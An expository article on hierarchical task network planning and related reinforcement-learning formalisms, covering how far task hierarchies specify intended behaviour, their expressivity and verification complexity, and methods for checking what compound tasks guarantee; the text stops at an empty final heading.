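# How far task hierarchies specify AI behaviour: lessons from hierarchical planning

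## What is a task hierarchy, and when does it specify behaviour?

A task hierarchy describes a job in layers. The whole job is at the top, the smaller jobs that make it up are below it, and the steps that a machine can carry out without further instruction are at the bottom. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that works out courses of action in advance, have written such hierarchies since the 1970s. The best-known form is the hierarchical task network (HTN). Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its behaviour by trial and error, has several versions of its own. In nearly all of them, a person writes part of the behaviour and a program supplies the rest.

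A task hierarchy always specifies some behaviour, but rarely all of it. Whether it specifies the behaviour its author intended is a separate question, and we need a few terms to state it precisely.

### States, actions and goals

A planner works on a model of the world. A *state* is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, use the example of a person, a set of keys and a front door. The person is inside or outside, has the keys or lacks them, and the door is locked or open. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 possible states.

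A *primitive action* is a step the agent can execute directly. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. Unlocking the door requires a locked door and keys in hand, and afterwards the door is no longer locked. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for its robot Shakey. It represents an action as three sets of facts, *pre*, *add* and *del*. The action is possible in state *s* if *s* contains everything in *pre*, and it leads to the new state

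*s′* = (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*

which means that the facts in *del* drop out and the facts in *add* come in.

In classical planning, the user specifies a *goal*, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and the planner can choose any executable sequence of actions that achieves it. Suppose a person starts inside, without keys, behind a locked door, and the goal is to be outside with the keys. One plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. This leaves the house unlocked, but it is still a solution because the goal includes no fact about the door. A more roundabout plan would also be a solution if it ended with the person outside with the keys.

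### Compound tasks and methods

A task hierarchy limits how a planner may reach a goal. It adds *compound tasks*, which the planner must break into smaller tasks before anyone can carry them out, and *methods*, each of which gives one allowed way to break down a compound task. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, give a method four parts: a name, the compound task it applies to, its preconditions, and a sequence of subtasks. In their example, a boat searches for survivors after a tsunami, and the task of exploring an island's coast has two methods. If the boat has not yet explored the coast, it goes round the whole perimeter from the nearest point. If it has already explored part of the coast, it surveys only the remainder.

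The definition of a solution changes accordingly. In the version that *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (2019) sets out, a network of tasks solves an HTN problem if it meets these conditions:

- a series of method applications leads to it from the initial tasks;
- it contains no compound task;
- the agent can execute its actions, in some order, from the initial state.

A sequence of primitive actions produced by this process is a *refinement* of the original task. The user gives an HTN planner a task to perform, rather than a state to reach as in classical planning. Even if a sequence of actions is executable and reaches the state the user wanted, an HTN planner will not return it unless some chain of methods produces it from the task.

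*Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains* (Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava, 1998) illustrates the difference with a travel example that recurs throughout this section. The compound task is to travel from one place to another, say from Phoenix to San Francisco. The traveller can go by bus or by train. Each of these is also a compound task, which breaks down into getting in, buying a ticket and getting out at the destination. The paper gives the full method for the bus, in which the traveller gets in, then buys the ticket, then gets out. The traveller must also stay on the bus from boarding until getting out, and keep the ticket from purchase until getting out.

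There is one more primitive action in the example, hitchhiking. It too takes the traveller to San Francisco, but it belongs to no method.

A classical planner given the goal of being in San Francisco may return a one-step plan to hitchhike, or a plan to ride the bus without a ticket. An HTN planner given the task of travelling can only plan a paid trip by bus or train, because its hierarchy leaves out hitchhiking and fare-dodging. Being able to exclude behaviour without writing a rule against it is a good part of what makes hierarchies attractive as specifications.

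### Policy and reward

Reinforcement learning starts without a finished plan. At each time step the agent perceives the state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard account, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, summarise, the agent tries to learn the policy π with the highest value

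V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Here *s* is the state the agent starts from, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it then collects, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward takes the place of the goal in planning, but it ranks behaviours instead of sorting them into solutions and failures. A designer could give the traveller a reward for reaching San Francisco, subtract a little for every hour of travel, and leave the learner to find out whether the train is worth taking.

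That scheme has no layers, since every choice concerns a single step. Sutton and colleagues also begin their paper with a traveller, who decides whether to make a journey, then whether to fly or drive, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift a telephone to call a taxi. They introduce the *option* so that a learner can choose at the higher levels. An option is a reusable piece of behaviour that consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. An option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops once the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step.

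Going by bus could be an option that can start at any bus station and stops on arrival. Those two conditions alone leave buying a ticket entirely to the option's policy, whereas the HTN method explicitly includes the purchase.

### Permitted and intended behaviour

Two sets let us compare a task structure with what its author wanted. The *permitted set* contains all behaviours that satisfy the written structure. The *intended set* contains all behaviours that its author would accept. If the two sets are the same, the structure specifies the behaviour completely. But the permitted set can include behaviours the author would reject, or leave out behaviours the author would accept, and both happen in the bus method.

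A passenger could board in Phoenix, ride the whole way, and buy a ticket as the bus pulls into San Francisco. The method allows this because the passenger boards, buys the ticket and gets out in that order, stays on the bus in between, and keeps the ticket to the end. But it is hardly the behaviour wanted. Whoever wrote the method presumably meant the fare to cover the ride, but the ordering doesn't limit how long after boarding the passenger can buy the ticket.

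Few people writing a travel hierarchy would object to a passenger who buys a ticket at the counter and then boards, but the method rules this out because it puts boarding before buying. This behaviour is wanted but not allowed. Deleting that ordering constraint would allow it, but would not rule out the late payer's behaviour.

Hitchhiking is harder to classify. Kambhampati and colleagues count it as unacceptable because they treat the methods as a record of what the user regards as a good plan. On that reading, omitting it is correct. The omission would be a mistake if the author had forgotten about hitchhiking, or would have been glad of a lift on a day when no buses or trains were running. The written methods would be the same in either case, so a reader can work out from them which plans are permitted but has to know something about the author to tell which plans were intended.

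Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish *planner completeness*, which means that the planner can return every solution the methods allow, from *schema completeness*, which means that the methods cover every desirable solution to every problem of interest. An algorithm can guarantee planner completeness, but whoever writes the methods is responsible for schema completeness, and in practice someone has to check it by interactive testing, which Kambhampati and colleagues call tedious. In 1998 they were surprised at how few reports of HTN applications acknowledged the need for this testing, and they named Steve Chien's work on image processing for NASA as the exception. Two decades later, *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* still counts it as a drawback in some domains that the designer must make sure the hierarchy can produce all the desired plans.

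Schema completeness means that the intended set lies inside the permitted set. It doesn't rule out unintended behaviour, such as the late payer's. A hierarchy that allowed every executable sequence of actions would be schema-complete but would specify nothing.

Errors like the late payer's also occur outside toy examples. According to Aiello and Georgievski, the organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known HTN planner, because faults in its hand-written domain knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the competition's problems. These faults were unusually easy to catch because the problems came with stated goals that a referee could check each plan against. Most people who write task hierarchies have no comparable list of what they would accept.

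### From NOAH to language models

The idea goes back to NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), a set of programs that *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) presented as a framework for storing expertise about actions. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) built on it with Nonlin, whose examples include a house-building hierarchy in which decorating expands into six jobs, from fastening the plasterboard to painting. When several methods fitted a task, NOAH chose one and could not go back, while Nonlin kept the alternatives for later use. SIPE and O-Plan both date from 1984 and found industrial applications, according to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014). *SHOP* (Nau, Cao and colleagues, 1999) introduced a simpler planner that works through tasks in the order in which the agent will execute them, so it can track the state of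 the world at every point. Options appeared in the same year. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) proposed the *policy sketch*, a bare sequence of subtask names, such as "get wood" followed by a visit to a crafting station. The learner receives no definition of any of the subtasks.

A *planning sketch* is a set of rules, over defined features of the state, that specify the next subgoal. It shares little with a policy sketch except the name. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) introduced planning sketches, and *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) developed them further. People can write the rules by hand, or a program can learn them from small examples.

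| Formalism | What the designer writes | What the machine fills in |
|---|---|---|
| HTN | Primitive actions, compound tasks and the methods for each | Which method to apply to each task, and the order of steps where the methods leave it open |
| Options | Where each option may start and when it stops; often its policy too | Which option to take in which state, and any policy the designer left out |
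| Policy sketch | The names of the subtasks in order, and a reward for the whole task | Everything the agent does under each name, including when to stop |
| Planning sketch | Rules that give the next subgoal | The actions that reach each subgoal |

The usual division of labour, described in the middle column, has begun to shift. Rizzo and colleagues still have a designer write the methods for their rescue boat, but they also mention ChatHTN, a planner that asks ChatGPT how to break up a task when no written method fits. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model produces every decomposition while the work is under way, and the user supplies the top-level task, the available tools and the kinds of worker. The system checks that each proposed set of subtasks covers its parent task and that no subtasks wait on one another in a circle. Coverage again depends on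 what someone intended, but the user, whose intentions count, no longer writes the structure.

Some proposals for AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, divide a task too large for anyone to supervise into parts that a person can check. These proposals work only if the person would accept the overall behaviour whenever it satisfies every part, so their supporters need to know how far a task structure can ensure this.

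## Which behaviours does a hierarchical task network permit?

The set of behaviours an HTN permits has an exact definition. *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2014) uses a compact version that Thomas Geier and Pascal Bercher published in 2011.

### From task network to solution

A *task network* is a triple (T, ≺, α). T is a set of labels called identifiers, ≺ is a partial order on T, which may leave some pairs unordered, and α gives each identifier the name of a task. Identifiers are needed because a plan can contain the same action twice, and they distinguish the two occurrences in the ordering. For the bus trip, T is {1, 2, 3}, the order is 1 ≺ 2 ≺ 3, and α assigns getting in to 1, buying a ticket to 2 and getting out to 3.

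In this version, a method is just a pair (c, tn), where c is the name of a compound task and tn is a task network that may replace it.

In a *decomposition*, the planner picks an identifier t whose task is c, removes it, and puts a fresh copy of tn in its place. The new tasks keep the order they have in tn. Any task that came before t now comes before all of them, and any task that came after t comes after all of them. A task that had no order relative to t has none relative to the new tasks.

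A solution must meet the conditions given earlier. Stated exactly, the last condition is that the network has at least one executable *linearisation*, which is a complete ordering of its tasks that respects ≺. Some planners are stricter and require every linearisation to be executable.

Since behaviour happens in sequence, the permitted set consists of all the executable linearisations of all the solutions. Höller and colleagues use a convenient way of writing this in their proofs:

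permitted set = (sequences the methods generate) ∩ (sequences the agent can execute)

Neither part includes a goal. *HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language as a common input format for hierarchical planners, and made the goal optional because HTN problems often have none. A modeller can still specify a goal by adding a final action whose preconditions are the goal facts.

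Leaving out the goal is sometimes an advantage. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* gives an example from Robert Goldman, in which doctors know that a course of treatment works but would find it hard to model why in terms of states and effects. They can write the treatment as a method without that explanation. But a planner will then accept the treatment even in a case where it does no good, unless the method's author has also attached effects to the compound task, as some variants of the formalism allow.

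### Counting the permitted set

The trip to San Francisco by itself permits only two sequences, because the bus method and the train method each have three steps in a fixed order.

Now give the traveller a second task, sending a letter, with a single method of three ordered steps: write it, seal it, post it. The initial network contains both tasks and puts no order between them, so their steps can interleave in any way that keeps each set of three in order. Choosing a sequence amounts to choosing which three of the six positions go to the trip:

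6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

With two methods for the trip, the hierarchy generates 40 sequences. If the steps of the letter could be done in any order, there would be 6!/3! = 120 sequences for each method.

Some of the 40 sequences cannot be executed if the traveller can post a letter only when off the bus or train. If the traveller posts it before boarding, only one sequence is possible. If the traveller posts it after getting out, posting is the last step, and writing and sealing can be interleaved with the three steps of the trip in 10 ways. That makes 11 sequences for each method and 22 altogether. The author wrote three short methods but would have to check 22 behaviours to see whether all were acceptable.

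A single recursive method can make such a review impossible. If we add a third way to travel, in which the passenger rides one circuit of a city tram and then travels, the task of travelling appears among its own subtasks. The planner can then apply the method any number of times, and there are two plans for each number of circuits, so the hierarchy permits infinitely many plans. Only a recursive hierarchy can do this, because without recursion the number of decompositions has an upper limit. But recursion does not guarantee an infinite set. If each circuit used up a token and the passenger had only one, there would be four plans.

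Recursion is common in practical hierarchies, often for good reason. The running example in *HDDL* is a truck that delivers packages. One recursive method for getting to a place is to get to some intermediate place first and then drive the last stretch. Höller and colleagues introduce this method for destinations with no direct road from the truck's position, but the method does not include that condition. The roads in their sample problem run both ways, so the method also permits the truck to shuttle between two towns any number of times before it collects anything.

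### What a hierarchy can require that a goal cannot

Even an infinite set of permitted plans can be classified by its structure. Höller and colleagues do this in their 2014 paper by treating each action as a letter and each plan as a word, which makes the set of plans a *formal language*. Linguists and computer scientists classify such languages by how much memory a machine needs to recognise their words. A *regular* language needs only a fixed number of memory states. A *context-free* language also needs a stack, which can keep track of nested pairs such as brackets. A *context-sensitive* language needs a working memory that may grow in proportion to the word's length.

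Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) proved in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* that the sets of plans classical planning can produce are only some of the regular languages. An action removes and adds the same facts each time, so repeating it immediately changes nothing. Suppose a user wants a machine to sound its horn (action *a*) exactly three times. If the goal holds after three blasts, it already held after one, and the planner may stop there. No choice of goal and preconditions for this one action will produce the set {*aaa*}, or even the set of plans with at least two blasts. An HTN can produce {*aaa*} with one method that has three subtasks.

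In their other example, a user will accept the actions *a*, *b* and *c* in any order except *abc*. A classical planner can accept the other five orders only if each action is possible at the start and none destroys a fact that a later action or the goal depends on. But then *abc* is also executable and reaches the goal. An HTN author can exclude *abc* by writing five methods, one for each acceptable order.

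In all these cases, a goal is a test on the final state, so two executable sequences that end in the same state pass or fail together. Methods apply to the sequence itself, which also lets an author put into the hierarchy what would otherwise have to be in the state. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* that the methods in a transport problem can keep track of where every truck is without any facts about location. The primitive actions in such a model make no sense on their own, because only the methods prevent a truck from unloading in a town it has never reached.

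The horn and the forbidden order are weaker evidence for hierarchies than they look. Classical planning with *conditional effects*, where what an action changes depends on the state it starts from, expresses exactly the regular languages. These include every finite set of plans, and so both examples. It cannot express matching without an upper limit. Suppose a worker may take any number of tools from a workshop but must then return the same number. A hierarchy can express this job with two methods: take a tool and return a tool, or take a tool, do the job again, and return a tool. With *a* for taking and *b* for returning, the plans are *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on. A classical planner cannot produce exactly this set, because it has a fixed list of yes-or-no facts and can only count up to some limit.

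An HTN in which every method puts its subtasks in a complete order can express exactly the context-free languages. Each method works like a grammar rule, with compound tasks as the phrases and primitive actions as the words. HTNs in general can express more because they allow tasks to interleave. If a network contains two workshop jobs with no order between them, one producing *aⁿbⁿ* and the other *cᵐdᵐ*, it permits every interleaving of the two. One of these is *aaccbbdd*, where the pairs cross instead of nesting, so a single stack cannot match both. Replacing the network with two ordered methods, one for each order of the jobs, would lose every plan in which the jobs overlap. An author could list every interleaving of two fixed-length tasks as a separate method, but no finite list covers jobs of unlimited length.

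Every set of plans that an HTN permits is context-sensitive, but HTNs cannot express every context-sensitive set. For example, no HTN permits exactly the plans that repeat one action a prime number of times.

How much this matters in practice depends on plan length. If length is capped, the permitted set is finite, and a classical model with conditional effects could reproduce it exactly, though it might need an enormous number of facts. The comparison with formal languages does not account for model size, as the 2016 paper acknowledges. For bounded jobs, then, a hierarchy's advantage is that an author can write the constraint briefly and read it back later.

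### One file, two permitted sets

The same task hierarchy can permit different behaviours under different planners, because planners differ in how they treat method preconditions. In SHOP and its successors, a method's precondition must hold immediately before the method's first action. HDDL turns the precondition into a separate checking step that comes before the method's other subtasks, but not necessarily immediately before them. If every network is totally ordered, nothing can change the state between the check and the first action, so the two interpretations agree.

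Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, shows how the two readings differ in other cases. A robot must load and then dispatch an order, using a method that requires an open loading bay. It must also do maintenance on the bay by closing it and later reopening it. The two tasks can be done in any order relative to each other, so their steps can be interleaved in 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 ways. Under the HDDL reading, all six are solutions, since the robot can check at the very beginning that the bay is open. It may then close the bay, load and dispatch the order through the closed bay, and reopen it. The SHOP reading excludes the two sequences in which the robot loads the order while the bay is closed, leaving four.

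One of those four sequences is still odd: load, close the bay, dispatch, reopen. A method precondition applies only at the start of the method, so the stricter reading does not require the bay to be open for the second step, dispatching. An author who wants the bay open throughout has to make an open bay a precondition of both loading and dispatching, which leaves three sequences. In a slightly larger version of the problem, which adds a third shipping action that may come at any point, Oates counts 30 permitted sequences under the HDDL reading and 19 under the SHOP reading.

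The designers of HDDL knew about the problem but adopted the weaker reading because they saw no easy way to translate the stricter one into standard HTN planning. Oates found such a translation in November 2026. Each method marks in advance the subtask that will supply its first action, and two extra facts prevent any unrelated action between the check and that first action. A proof machine-checked in the proof language Lean shows that the translation preserves the stricter reading exactly. Planners built for HDDL can therefore now enforce either reading, but an HDDL file has no place to declare which one is intended, and Oates recommends adding one.

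### What it costs to know the permitted set

Even after we settle how to read a hierarchy, it can be hard to find out what it permits, or whether it permits anything at all. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that the second question is *undecidable* for HTNs in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Their proof uses two tasks that run side by side, each generating a word from a different context-free grammar, with preconditions that force the words to match letter by letter. A plan exists only if the grammars have a word in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. A planner that searches systematically will find a plan if there is one, but may otherwise run for ever.

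The same result limits what an author can learn about unwanted behaviour. Suppose the author wants to know whether some permitted plan ends with a traveller in San Francisco who never paid. Adding a final action that is possible only in that state turns this into a question about whether a plan exists. A general procedure for certifying that hierarchies never lead to a given bad outcome would also settle whether a plan exists, so no such procedure is possible.

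Some restrictions on the hierarchy make plan existence decidable. If every network is totally ordered and the problem is *ground*, which means that its tasks contain no variables, plan existence is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Aiello and Georgievski list further cases, including problems in which each method has at most one compound subtask and that subtask comes last. Plan existence for these problems is PSPACE-complete without variables, so the memory required grows only polynomially, and EXPSPACE-complete with variables. The table lists the main results for ground problems and the sets of plans that each kind of problem can express.

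| Kind of problem | Sets of plans it can express | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning without conditional effects | Some of the regular languages | PSPACE-complete |
| HTN without recursion | Exactly the finite sets | Decidable |
| HTN with every network totally ordered | Exactly the context-free languages | EXPTIME-complete |
| HTN in general | All context-free languages and some others | Undecidable |

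So task hierarchies that allow both recursion and tasks running side by side are the most expressive, but there is no general method for auditing them.

In classical planning, a finished plan is easy to check by confirming that each action is possible in turn and that the final state meets the goal. Checking an HTN plan also requires finding out whether the methods could have produced that sequence of actions. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, even when the sequence is already known to be executable. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

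Checking whether a network permits a given sequence of actions is hard even in very simple problems. In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) removed the compound tasks, preconditions and effects, leaving only separate chains of actions that used two action names in total. A workshop, for example, might have many jobs, each a fixed list of drilling and sanding steps, and a log that records only "drill" or "sand" for each step. Deciding whether the log is a correct interleaving of the lists is still NP-complete, because each entry could belong to many different jobs. The problem becomes easy if there is only one list, or if the steps have no order at all and can simply be counted. Brand and colleagues also found a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of primitive actions in which the number of parallel chains stays below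 a fixed bound, however many isolated steps surround them.

A plan is easier to check when the planner also outputs the decomposition it used, as Höller and colleagues proposed for an HTN track at the International Planning Competition. A referee can then follow the methods from the initial task down to the actions and confirm each step quickly. Someone who sees only the actions, as when watching another agent at work, does not have the decomposition to follow.

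### Which orderings come from the methods

A finished plan usually contains more order than the hierarchy requires. Many planners return a single sequence of actions, and a reader cannot tell from it which orderings matter. In one plan, the traveller writes the letter before boarding, but writing it on the bus would have worked equally well.

Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) show in *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* how to separate the orderings a plan needs from those it can drop. They keep an ordering between two actions if the methods impose it or if the actions interfere, for instance because the first supplies a fact that the second needs, or the second deletes a fact that the first needs. They drop all other orderings. One of their two algorithms applies this test to each ordered pair. The other treats the whole plan as an optimisation problem and removes as many orderings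 as it can while every precondition still has an action to supply it.

Togarepi and colleagues tried both algorithms on 71 problems from the 2023 competition, using plans from the planner PANDA. The stronger algorithm reduced the average number of orderings from 133.90 to 120.52, about 10 per cent. The results varied widely between domains. In the satellite problems, 27.67 per cent of the orderings were unnecessary, while in a domain built on Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about matching strings, the algorithms could not remove any. The average probably understates how many orderings are unnecessary in larger problems, since the reductions were bigger on harder instances but the researchers had no plans for most of the hardest ones.

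So roughly nine-tenths of the orderings in these plans had a reason, but the figures combine two different reasons. Some orderings are there because actions interfere with each other in the model's world, and no author could safely delete them. The rest come from methods an author wrote, and the algorithms keep them whether or not they serve a purpose. In the bus trip, the algorithms would keep the constraint that boarding comes before buying a ticket, which rules out a passenger who pays at the counter, just because it is in the method.

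## What does the name of a task guarantee, and how can that be checked?

In standard HTN planning, the name of a compound task guarantees nothing. Primitive actions have preconditions and effects, but a compound task is only a symbol that the methods replace. If someone renamed "travel" to "stay at home" throughout the hierarchy, the planner would return the same trips from Phoenix to San Francisco.

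People who read a hierarchy still rely on the names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes this passage and finds the same habit in benchmarks named after the skills their makers hope to test. Sussman and McDermott, in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, had earlier objected that the basic operations of PLANNER, an early AI programming language, had powerful names but only superficial power.

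McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding, a passage also quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023). This is a hard test for a program that is supposed to understand, but it is a fair one for a task hierarchy, because if we rename the travel task G0034, we can still work out where the traveller ends up from the effects of the primitive actions. Some planning researchers have used this to check a compound task's methods against the author's declaration of what the task should do. Others compute what the task does from its methods alone.

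### Checking methods against a declaration

Several hierarchical formalisms let an author attach preconditions and effects to a compound task. A *legality criterion* is a rule about how these declarations must relate to the task's methods. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveys the criteria in the literature and illustrates them with a robot arm that moves an object.

Suppose the arm should move a cup from a shelf to a table. The move task has one precondition, that the cup is on the shelf, and two effects, that the cup is on the table and no longer on the shelf. Its method has two actions, pick and then place. Picking requires the cup to be on the shelf and the hand to be open, and leaves the arm holding the cup. Placing requires the arm to be holding the cup, and leaves the cup on the table and the hand open. The method also contains a *causal link*, which specifies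 that picking leaves the arm holding the cup, as placing requires, and that no step in between may undo this. This method meets all four criteria that Bercher and colleagues define formally, but a faulty method can also meet some of them.

The weakest is *downward compatibility*. For each declared precondition, some step in the method must need it without another step already supplying it, and for each declared effect, some step must produce it. Suppose the arm picks the cup up from the shelf, places it on the table, picks it up again and puts it back on the shelf. This method is downward compatible because one step puts the cup on the table, even though the cup ends up back on the shelf.

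Young, Pollack and Moore proposed a criterion in 1994 that also requires chains of causal links between the declared preconditions and the declared effects. It rules out methods in which no such chain connects the step that needs the cup on the shelf to the step that puts a cup on the table. But the there-and-back method contains the required chain in its first half, so it passes this criterion too, at least as Bercher and colleagues formulate the criterion.

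Yang's 1990 criterion does exclude it. For each declared effect, the method must contain a step that produces the effect and comes after every step that would undo it. A step also may not destroy a fact that a later step needs, unless another step restores it in between. However, the criterion does not ensure that the facts a step needs hold in the first place. For example, if an arm can pick only with the light on and place only with the light off, the method of picking and then placing passes, even though it has no step that switches the light off.

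Biundo and Schattenberg's 2001 criterion concerns outcomes, and Bercher and colleagues adapt it to methods with partially ordered steps. Whenever the declared preconditions hold and the agent can execute the steps in every order the method allows, the declared effects must hold at the end. There must be at least one state from which all this happens, which rules out the method with the light. Any step that can come first must also need the declared preconditions. Of the four criteria, this one comes closest to what people mean by "moving a cup".

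A method that passes this check can still fail if it contains other compound tasks, because the check relies on their declarations, which may be incomplete. Suppose that delivering a cup consists of moving it to the table and then tidying the table. Tidying has one declared precondition, an open hand, and one declared effect, a clean table. Its method is to pick up the cup, drop it in the bin and wipe the table. This method passes because the table ends up clean. The delivery method also passes, even though the cup ends up in the bin, because the declared effects of tidying don't include moving the cup.

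The table shows the results of applying the four criteria to these methods and to another in which the arm turns the cup upside down on the way.

| Faulty method | Downward compatibility | Young, Pollack and Moore | Yang | Biundo and Schattenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the cup to the table and back again | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Picks with the light on, places with it off | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
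| Delivers the cup, then tidies it into the bin | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Turns the cup over on the way and spills the coffee | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The spilled coffee gets through because declared effects are a minimum. All four criteria allow a method to have any number of other effects.

Undeclared preconditions are also a problem, as when moving the cup requires an open hand but the declaration doesn't mention it. Russell and Norvig proposed a rule that would expose this omission by requiring a task to declare every precondition that a method does not supply for itself. The rule works badly for tasks with more than one method. Travelling would have to declare the preconditions of both the bus trip and the train trip, so a traveller could not take the bus unless a train was also available. Bercher and colleagues left the rule out of their analysis because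 it can conflict with downward compatibility.

None of the four formal criteria requires an author to declare a task's preconditions or effects, and a task that declares none meets the criteria easily. Bercher and colleagues use this in a proof. They wrap each primitive action in its own compound task, with no declared preconditions or effects, and use these wrappers in place of the actions in all other methods. Any HTN problem rewritten this way meets all four criteria and keeps the same solutions. The criteria therefore don't make planning easier in general, and whether a plan exists remains undecidable.

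Bercher and colleagues later published an erratum to another result in the same paper. Checking whether a plan is a solution is NP-complete in their formalism when the problem has no hierarchy, as they showed in a 2022 follow-up. They had claimed that it takes only polynomial time. The erratum does not affect the criteria.

### Computing what a task does

Olz, Biundo and Bercher (2021), in *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks*, do without declarations. They consider only totally ordered hierarchies. For a compound task *c*, let E(*c*) be the set of states in which the agent can execute at least one refinement of *c*. For each such state *s*, let R_s(*c*) be the set of states in which those refinements can end. Three definitions follow:

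- A *mandatory precondition* is a fact that holds in every state in E(*c*).
- A *guaranteed effect* is a fact that holds in every possible end state and is not a mandatory precondition.
- A *possible effect* is a fact that at least one executable refinement can change from false to true.

In symbols, the guaranteed effects are

eff⁺(*c*) = ( ⋂ s′ over all *s* in E(*c*) and all *s*′ in R_s(*c*) ) \ ( ⋂ *s* over all *s* in E(*c*) )

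There are matching definitions for facts that a task makes false.

For the travel task, suppose that a traveller must be in Phoenix to board the bus or the train, is in San Francisco after getting out, and keeps any ticket. Being in Phoenix is then a mandatory precondition, and being in San Francisco is a guaranteed effect because both refinements end there. Holding a bus ticket is only a possible effect, because a traveller who takes the train need not have one. The same analysis would reveal the fault in the delivery task, because none of its refinements leaves the cup on the table.

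The analysis treats each fact separately, which loses some information. Every traveller arrives with one of two kinds of ticket, but neither kind is a guaranteed effect, so the analysis misses the guarantee of having a ticket unless the model has a single fact for holding either kind. The list of possible effects includes both tickets but doesn't show that no single trip provides both.

The definitions also compare only the beginning and end of a task. The passenger who pays on boarding and the one who pays as the bus pulls into San Francisco both arrive with a ticket, so their trips have the same effects.

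To compute these sets, Olz and colleagues turn each question into a planning problem. For example, to check whether arriving in San Francisco is a possible effect of travelling, the planner starts from a state in which every fact is true except being in San Francisco, and searches for a way to carry out the task that makes this fact true. The extra facts can't violate any precondition, since preconditions in this formalism only require facts to be true. Arrival is guaranteed if the planner can also prove that no refinement ends with the traveller anywhere else.

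Many of the starting states are physically impossible, and including them can hide real guarantees. In an example from Olz and colleagues, a truck drives to town C from A or B. The definitions include a state in which the truck is in A and B at once. It can then drive from A to C while still being in B, so leaving B is not a guaranteed effect. They suggest excluding inconsistent states.

In general, finding a task's preconditions and effects is as hard as planning, and so EXPTIME-complete for totally ordered hierarchies. Olz and colleagues therefore offer a version that runs in polynomial time. It ignores whether the agent can execute a refinement and considers only the refinement's actions and their order. To decide whether a task makes a fact true, the algorithm discards every action that neither adds nor deletes the fact, then finds which of the remaining actions could come last. The fact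 is a guaranteed effect if all of these actions add it and every refinement contains at least one of them.

The fast version is less precise because it also counts refinements that nobody could carry out. Suppose the travel hierarchy has a faulty third method in which the passenger gets off in Los Angeles and then shows the driver a ticket, which is possible only on board. The exact analysis ignores this method because it can never be executed. The fast version includes it, and so no longer lists arrival in San Francisco as guaranteed. In general, the fast version may list too many possible effects and too few guaranteed effects and preconditions. Any guaranteed effect it does list holds after every executable refinement, though it may be a fact that also had to be true before the task started.

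Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, measured the loss on problems from the planning competitions. In the domains they could compare, the fast version found every mandatory precondition of the compound tasks and every fact the tasks were guaranteed to make false. But it found only 63.67 per cent of the facts they were guaranteed to make true, and almost none in three domains. So if an expected effect is missing from the fast version's list, a modeller can't conclude that the task doesn't guarantee it.

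These figures come from the easier cases. For most of the 26 domains, Olz and colleagues analysed only the first problem, and in several domains they could not complete the exact analysis even with a limit of 15 days per problem. They also corrected an omission that Patrik Haslum had pointed out in the 2021 paper. The fast algorithm can give wrong results if some task can never be broken down completely into primitive actions. For example, travelling could never be broken down completely if the only way to travel were to ride a circuit of the city tram and then travel.

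The exact results also show how little a task's name can guarantee. In a bartending domain, the average compound task could make about 15 facts true but was guaranteed to make only 2 of them true. In a domain about lamps, the compound tasks had no guaranteed effects or mandatory preconditions.

### Does this information help people?

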